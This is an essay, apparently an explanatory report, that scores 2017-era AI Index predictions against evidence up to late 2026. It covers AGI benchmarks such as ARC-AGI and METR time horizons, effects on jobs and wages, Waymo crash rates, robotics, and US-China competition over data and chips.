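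Estimates of what AI is worth to its users avoid this problem. Stanford HAI describes a study that asked Americans how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month. The average among users was $125 in early 2026, or about $172 billion a year for the country. The median was $11.40, so a minority of users account for most of the value.

Some economists think a crash is close. Grotteria and Othen (2026), in *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*, put the chance that AI is in a financial bubble at 97%. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*, they used a language model to go through about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* and score those about financial markets for signs of speculation. The same measure stood at 94% before the dot-com crash.

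The index measures how closely today's financial journalism resembles journalism from past bubbles, and the researchers admit that journalists often "cry wolf". The index is decent evidence that a bubble exists but much weaker evidence that the bubble is bursting now, and it can't show whether the end would be gentle.

RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) describes Wooldridge's prediction that commercial pressure will cause a major AI disaster, such as a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles. He thinks this could permanently damage public trust and stifle interest in AI. In 2017 he worried about AI failing to deliver, but now he worries about AI that works well enough for companies to put it in charge of dangerous things. Either could produce a backlash, so his current view does not fit easily with his 2017 forecast.

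The verdicts on the first deflation can stand now because that fall has already happened. The verdict on a backlash has to wait for the 2027 AI Index report, the check Wooldridge chose. That report may be too early to show a crash. The 2026 edition came out in April with investment figures up to 2025, so the 2027 edition will probably stop at 2026, a year that includes Anthropic's offering. Wooldridge will probably pass his own test even if investment collapses a few months later.

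### Three measures of general AI

Wooldridge thought question answering was the closest thing to a measure of general AI in the 2017 report, but still "not quite general AI". Three later measures are attempts to do better, and each defines the problem differently.

The researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI puzzles to test whether a system can work out something new. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. People find this fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and that each task in the second, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

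The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games. The player gets no rules or stated goal, so it has to explore, plan and remember (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a system can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. Then they gave the tasks to AI systems and fitted a logistic curve to each system's results:

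*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

*P* is the probability that the system completes a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, and *β* sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon *h* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

Suppose a system has a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 0.7. A 15-minute task is two halvings shorter, so the exponent is −0.7 × 2 = −1.4 and the chance of success is 80%. A four-hour task is two doublings longer, so the chance is 20%. A system with a one-hour horizon doesn't necessarily succeed at everything a person can do in an hour, and it may not take an hour itself. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

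*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. To measure breadth, it takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a weight of 10%. These include general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, vision, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

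GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, looks very different depending on the measure. It solved about 10% of ARC-AGI-2, which almost looks like failure. METR gave it a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, which would make it a useful programmer. Its AGI score puts it a little over halfway to the level of an educated adult.

Each of these results is correct for what it measures. ARC-AGI deliberately leaves out most useful knowledge, METR's tasks leave out most work outside software, and the AGI score adds up abilities that may not make up for each other. A system that was perfect at everything else but could not store new memories would score 90%, even though it would start each day with no memory of the previous day's work. The AGI score comes closest to what Wooldridge meant by general AI. METR's horizon is more useful as a warning, because people can project its trend forward and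 it has no maximum score.

### Did AI improve suddenly?

Wooldridge wanted a test partly "to address or dispel fears about a sudden possible rise in general AI competence". Results on ARC-AGI have done more to support those fears than to dispel them. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025), and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November 2026 (ARC Prize, *Results*). ARC Prize also runs a contest for open-source programs that work offline. Faisal reports that its winning score rose from 24% to 91% in a year, so the gains weren't confined to the largest companies.

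Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. Leading models scored under 1% when it launched in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% and 100% in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

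The two scores come from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers. The standard harness lets a model select notes to carry forward. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had argued for the second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. The standard score is better for ranking models, but the adapted score is better for comparing them with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The harness can't explain the whole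 rise, because even three times GPT-5.6 Sol's score is far below 99.9%.

Sudden jumps in a score can come from gradual improvement underneath. In a game that takes 50 correct moves in a row to win, a player who gets each move right 95% of the time wins about 8% of games, and one who gets each move right 99% of the time wins about 61%. ARC-AGI-3 is more complicated, but the example shows how a small gain in reliability could produce a jump like the one between July and September. If a system goes from finishing 8% of its tasks to 61%, the people who use it or compete with it will still experience a sudden change.

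A better reason for doubt is that the rise may not be general. In ARC Prize's table, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The two tests have the same designers and similar aims, yet these models' good results on the first didn't carry over to the second.

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes this as a basic difference from people, whose skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things. Reading analogue clocks is a well-known example. Stanford HAI reports that a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet the best model at reading clocks was right only 50.1% of the time. That figure dates from April 2026 at the latest, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4, and the ARC-AGI scores show how quickly such a gap can close.

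OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of the AGI era. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. In an interview recorded on 2 July, two months before GPT-6 Astra came out, the philosopher Toby Ord told Wiblin (2026) that self-improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

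On this evidence, it was reasonable to fear a sudden rise in particular abilities, because one happened in 2026. A sudden rise in every ability at once has not happened, but none of the three measures could rule one out.

### Wooldridge's argument in 2026

Wooldridge remains sceptical. In February 2026 he gave a prize lecture at the Royal Society in London, *This is not the AI we were promised*. He argued that the popular expectation was that AI would be strictly logical, and that current systems are nothing like that. He complained that they can't tell what is true, contradict themselves, don't know their own limits and are "comically suggestible".

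Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) reports his explanation that language models mainly match patterns in huge amounts of text, whereas "algorithmic intelligence" computes exact and reliable answers to well-defined problems. He added that the models struggle to revise their beliefs consistently when they get new information, and that they have no body and no awareness of time or the state of the world. He also said they can do things most people can't, and that he didn't intend the lecture as an attack on AI.

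The best reply is that pattern matching and exact computation can work together. A model can write a program and run it, or have Lean check its proofs. GPT-6 Astra went further in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where ARC Prize found that it wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, felt vindicated. To win such a game, a player has to notice the state of its surroundings and drop wrong guesses about the rules, two of the things Wooldridge said current systems do badly.

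GPT-6 Astra came out more than six months after the lecture, so he couldn't have taken these results into account. They weaken his claim about revising beliefs more than his claim about reliability. Games and proof checkers give immediate feedback when a guess is wrong. Most questions people ask a chatbot come with no such check, so his complaints about truth and suggestibility still apply to them.

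Wooldridge is even more doubtful about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control. HowTheLightGetsIn's *Michael Wooldridge* quotes him as saying that "we know of no path" to it from current technology. Even if that is true, it is weak evidence about timing. By his own account, nobody in 2017 knew how to measure progress towards general AI, so researchers could have been on such a path without knowing it.

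### Mackworth's suggested tests

Mackworth noted that some people would favour the Turing test as a measure. In this test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked the Index to discuss whether using it was a good idea. Wooldridge rejected it as a measure of general AI. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on the test, last took place in 2019, before ChatGPT appeared.

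Jones and Bergen ran a proper version of the Turing test for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Judges talked to a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when they hadn't. The instruction doubled the score without making the model any more intelligent, which suggests that Wooldridge was right about the test.

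Captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, also failed to last as a metric. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer report in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that their program solved 100% of Google's picture challenges, compared with about 70% in earlier work. They used an ordinary image-recognition model, so a perfect score didn't require anything close to general AI. They also found that Google's system relies heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide who is human.

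RoboCup has lasted much better as a challenge, because robots are still nowhere near its target for 2050. In a June 2025 match in Beijing between teams of three humanoid robots, the players kept falling over, and staff carried two off on stretchers.

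## Were they right about jobs, self-driving cars, robots and China?

Lee was right that the United States and China would dominate AI, but mostly wrong about the reason. Thrun was right about how AI would learn office work, though it is still unclear whether people will get more creative or satisfying jobs. Driverless taxis now work well in some American cities, but robots still fail at most housework.

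| Author | Claim | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thrun, 2017 | AI will acquire skills by watching experts | Right |
| Thrun, 2017 | AI will free people from repetitive work in the not-so-distant future | Partly right |
| Thrun, 2017 | An era of unprecedented human creativity will follow | Too early to say |
| Thrun, 2017 | Google's car drives better than average drivers | Not scorable (description) |
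| Thrun, 2017 | One in nine jobs is at risk if self-driving taxis become dominant | Too early to say |
| Rus, 2017 | Automated cars will drive people to and from work | Partly right |
| Rus, 2017 | Jobs will become more satisfying | Too early to say |
| Rus, 2017 | Computers will be incapable of the creative, social and high-end tasks left to people | Wrong |
| Rus, 2017 | AI will bring customised health care | Too early to say |
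| Ng, 2017 | Deep learning in robotics will bring new manufacturing capabilities | Partly right |
| Brooks, 2018 | Most industrial robots contain little or no AI | Not scorable (description) |
| Brooks, 2018 | Any success for social home robots will rest heavily on AI | Too early to say |
| Lee, 2017 | A US-China duopoly in AI is inevitable and has already arrived | Right |
| Lee, 2017 | China's larger stock of consumer data will make it a strong AI power | Wrong |
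| Lee, 2017 | China will carry out its plan for 2030 well | Too early to say |
| Walsh, 2018 | The Index should measure state spending and military use | Not scorable (request), met in part |

### How AI learned from the best workers

Thrun expected AI systems to watch experts at work and gradually pick up their skills. He cited Cresta, a start-up that he said had doubled the effectiveness of online sales teams by pairing people with AI. He didn't mention his stake in the company, which lists him as a co-founder in 2017. Cresta's software prompts call-centre agents while they talk to customers. In an example from Fortune (2020), it prompts an agent to ask about tiles when a customer wants a kitchen sink.

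*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied a similar tool at a large software company. The tool used a version of GPT, and its makers trained it further on past customer chats. They labelled each chat with its outcome and marked the ones handled by top performers. The paper doesn't name the makers, but it thanks both Thrun and Cresta's chief executive, Zayd Enam, so the tool may well have been Cresta's.

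The data cover 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses. They got the tool at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. They used this equation:

*y*ᵢₜ = *δ*ₜ + *α*ᵢ + *β*AIᵢₜ + *γX*ᵢₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*y* is the number of problems that agent *i* solves per hour in month *t*. The term *δ* covers anything that affects all agents that month, such as tax season. *α* is the agent's usual level, *X* is the agent's experience, and *ε* is whatever remains. AI equals 1 once the agent has the tool, so *β* is the tool's effect. The estimate of *β* was 0.30 extra problems per hour, a gain of 15%. Leaving out *α* and *X* gives 24%, which is too high partly because the agents who got the tool were already better.

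The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, while the most skilled fifth gained nothing and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

Two further results suggest that the tool spread the habits of the best workers. Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones, and agents who had used the tool remained faster than they had been before using it, even when it broke down. They had apparently learned skills that the AI had picked up from their colleagues, which is very close to what Thrun described.

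His claim about repetitive work fits less well. The agents still decided what to send, and the tool helped them most with relatively rare problems, presumably because they already knew the answers to the common ones. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a less successful experiment at Alibaba, in which AI improved agents' conversations with customers but didn't solve more of the customers' problems, and disrupted the work of the best agents.

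Both studies tested AI as an assistant, but some of the Index's authors expected it to replace call-centre staff. In a 2017 panel discussion transcribed in Sinovation Ventures' *The Future of AI*, Lee predicted that call-centre agents would disappear completely, and Ng said his teams could automate a large fraction of the agents' work. Newer systems look more capable of this. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that AI agents' success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical computer tasks, rose from 20% to 77.3% in about a year. Thrun seems partly right, since AI now does a lot of repetitive work but most office workers still have plenty of it.

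### Who lost work

Young workers seem to have lost the most so far. According to Lynch, employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. Customer service shows a similar pattern.

The customer-support tool helped novices most, but a company whose novices work faster can also manage with fewer of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw that firms might respond by hiring more novices or by replacing them, but they could not tell from their data which would happen.

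*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates who had studied the subjects most exposed to AI. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

The losses may extend beyond the young. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to companies not hiring, rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

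AI can't be the whole explanation. The Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) dates the decline in the main white-collar sectors to late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just come out, and also attributes it to companies hiring too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the old trend continuing, and some of that growth might have ended anyway.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found no detectable effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured each one's exposure to AI from records of how people used Claude. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the figures for young developers, because a rise in employment among older workers can offset a fall among younger ones in the same occupation.

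They did find an effect on pay. Real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in the most exposed occupations, and the lowest earners did worst. Thrun had hoped that AI would free people from dull work, but these workers seem to be still doing it, for less pay than they would otherwise have earned.

### Satisfaction, creativity and health care

The customer-support study provides some support for Rus's view. Customers were politer to agents who had the tool and asked for a manager less often, and fewer new agents quit. Brynjolfsson told CBS News that workers seemed happier. But people sometimes stay in jobs they dislike, so fewer resignations are only indirect evidence of satisfaction.

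Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), more than 3,500 people did office-style tasks such as writing. They did better work with AI, but felt less motivated and more bored when they moved on to a task without it. Rus may still be right about jobs in which people use AI all the time.

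Rus's reason has held up poorly. She expected people to concentrate on creative, social and high-end tasks "that computers are incapable of". Unlike Horvitz's remark about toddlers, this was a claim about the future division of labour, so it can be scored. People still write fiction, keep each other company and prove theorems, but AI now does all three, and some of the theorems it has proved had defeated mathematicians for decades.

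Thrun bases his forecast of a creative era on a comparison with farming. Machines took over most farm work, and people became lawyers, doctors and engineers instead. The weak point is that farm machines couldn't do those new jobs, but AI can already do parts of them.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser tested a small version of the creativity claim. They asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated stories 8.1% higher for novelty when the writer could get up to five of these ideas than when the writer had no help. Less creative writers gained most, as the less skilled support agents had. But the stories written with AI were also more alike, so a society could have many more competent writers and less variety. Thrun probably did not have that outcome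 in mind when he wrote about a creative era.

Progress in health care is hard to judge because the evidence is poor. A review of more than 500 studies of clinical AI found that only 5% used real clinical data. Lynch reports that doctors in several hospital systems who used AI spent up to 83% less time writing notes, but that only reduces paperwork. "Digital twins" come closer to what Rus described. These are computer models of individual patients that doctors could use to choose treatments, and researchers published 372 papers on them in 2025, up from almost none in 2015.

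### Waymo against human drivers

Thrun once led Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. In the 2017 panel he said that by the time he left, the car could go about 300,000 miles before a safety driver had to take over. Google's report to California regulators doesn't fit this well. Between September 2014 and November 2015, its test drivers took control 341 times in about 424,000 miles because of a fault or for safety reasons. Thrun also bet that self-driving cars would arrive "basically in a year". Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about three years later.

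Waymo's robotaxi service now operates in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Its fleet had roughly 4,000 cars in October (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September, but the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

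El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's autonomous driving at 50 million miles per quarter. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 16,000. So far, Rus's prediction has come true for commuters in parts of these cities, but for almost no one else.

A fair comparison with human drivers has to allow for where the cars drive. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, attempted this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to the federal road safety agency and divided the count by the miles its cars had driven without anyone at the wheel. They calculated human crash rates for the same cities, road types and vehicle types.

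Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused an injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The biggest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where its rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

The company has an obvious interest in this result, though outsiders can check the public crash reports. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused less than one in the distance studied. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can be safer than average without being safer than a careful driver. Thrun compared the car only with average drivers, and later versions clearly pass that test, but this can't prove that the 2017 car did.

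His warning about jobs depends on self-driving taxis becoming the dominant form of daily transport, which has not happened. There may be early signs of trouble in Los Angeles, where ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo is the cause.

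### Robots in factories and homes

In his 2018 note Brooks objected to the Index's use of robot shipments as a measure of AI, because most industrial robots contained little or no AI. The only exceptions he knew of were those made by Rethink Robotics. He also suggested tracking home robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which do use some AI. Brooks had co-founded both Rethink and iRobot, the maker of the Roomba.

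Rethink shut down in October 2018, two months before the Index published Brooks's note. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer, Picea. Both failures are better evidence about the business of selling robots than about the AI inside them, and Brooks had made no forecast for either company.

Ng expected deep learning to give robots new uses in manufacturing. He had a commercial interest in the idea: a month after the Index came out, he launched Landing AI, which sells AI to manufacturers. Factories now use deep learning widely to spot defects, but that is mostly computer vision rather than robotics. Some factories also use robots that learn to handle objects. Figure, an American company, reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* (2025) that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a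 plant in South Carolina. This is a new use, but the robots repeat one task in a carefully arranged space.

The 2026 AI Index reports that robots had a success rate of 89.4% on a simulated benchmark, compared with 12% on real household tasks. A simulator can leave out problems such as slippery plates, worn motors and cupboards that don't quite close. Social home robots have not had a clear success either, so Brooks's remark that any success would depend on AI is still untested.

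### China's data and America's chips

Lee's claim that a US-Chinese duopoly in AI had "already arrived" was debatable in 2017. Shoham and colleagues found that Europe produced 28% of that year's AI papers, China 25% and the United States 17%. The claim is much easier to defend now. Lynch reports that American and Chinese models have traded the top performance ranking several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra has come out since then, so the gap may have widened.

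The gap is wider in private AI investment, which in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. China still ranked second in the world, and these figures leave out much of its state funding. Lynch cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds spent $912 billion between 2000 and 2023, but that covers many industries, so it can't simply be added to the AI total.

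Lee argued mainly from data. In his AI Index essay, he wrote that people in China paid by phone 50 times as often as Americans and ordered ten times as much food for delivery, and that shared bicycles sent 20 terabytes of data to their operators every day. Such records are useful for recommending products, detecting fraud or managing traffic, but much less useful for training a language model, which needs text and code. Much of that is on the public internet, where both American and Chinese companies can collect it.

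Chips turned out to be scarcer for China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money.

In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap" (November 2026), Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Two sites can't represent two countries, but the gap is large enough to show that China is short of computing capacity. Chinese models came close to American ones despite this shortage, and China's advantage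 in consumer data probably contributed little.

Lee's confidence in the government's plan has held up better. According to Shoham and colleagues, the plan aimed to match the world's most advanced AI by 2020 and make major theoretical breakthroughs by 2025, on the way to its 2030 target. China missed the first target in language models, where OpenAI's GPT-3 led in 2020. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, about five years late. China now also leads in AI papers, citations, patents and industrial robot installations, though Brooks would presumably not count the robots. Whether it is the main centre of AI innovation in 2030 will depend partly on how quickly it can make better chips.

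### Walsh's missing figures

Walsh asked the Index to break down investment by country, and it now does so for private investment. Data on state spending are still patchy, as the estimate for China's guidance funds shows. Walsh also wanted figures on autonomous weapons, but none of the twelve findings that Lynch selects from the 2026 report concerns military use. The third AI100 report, published in November 2026, discusses AI in battlefield targeting, but Walsh had asked for yearly figures.
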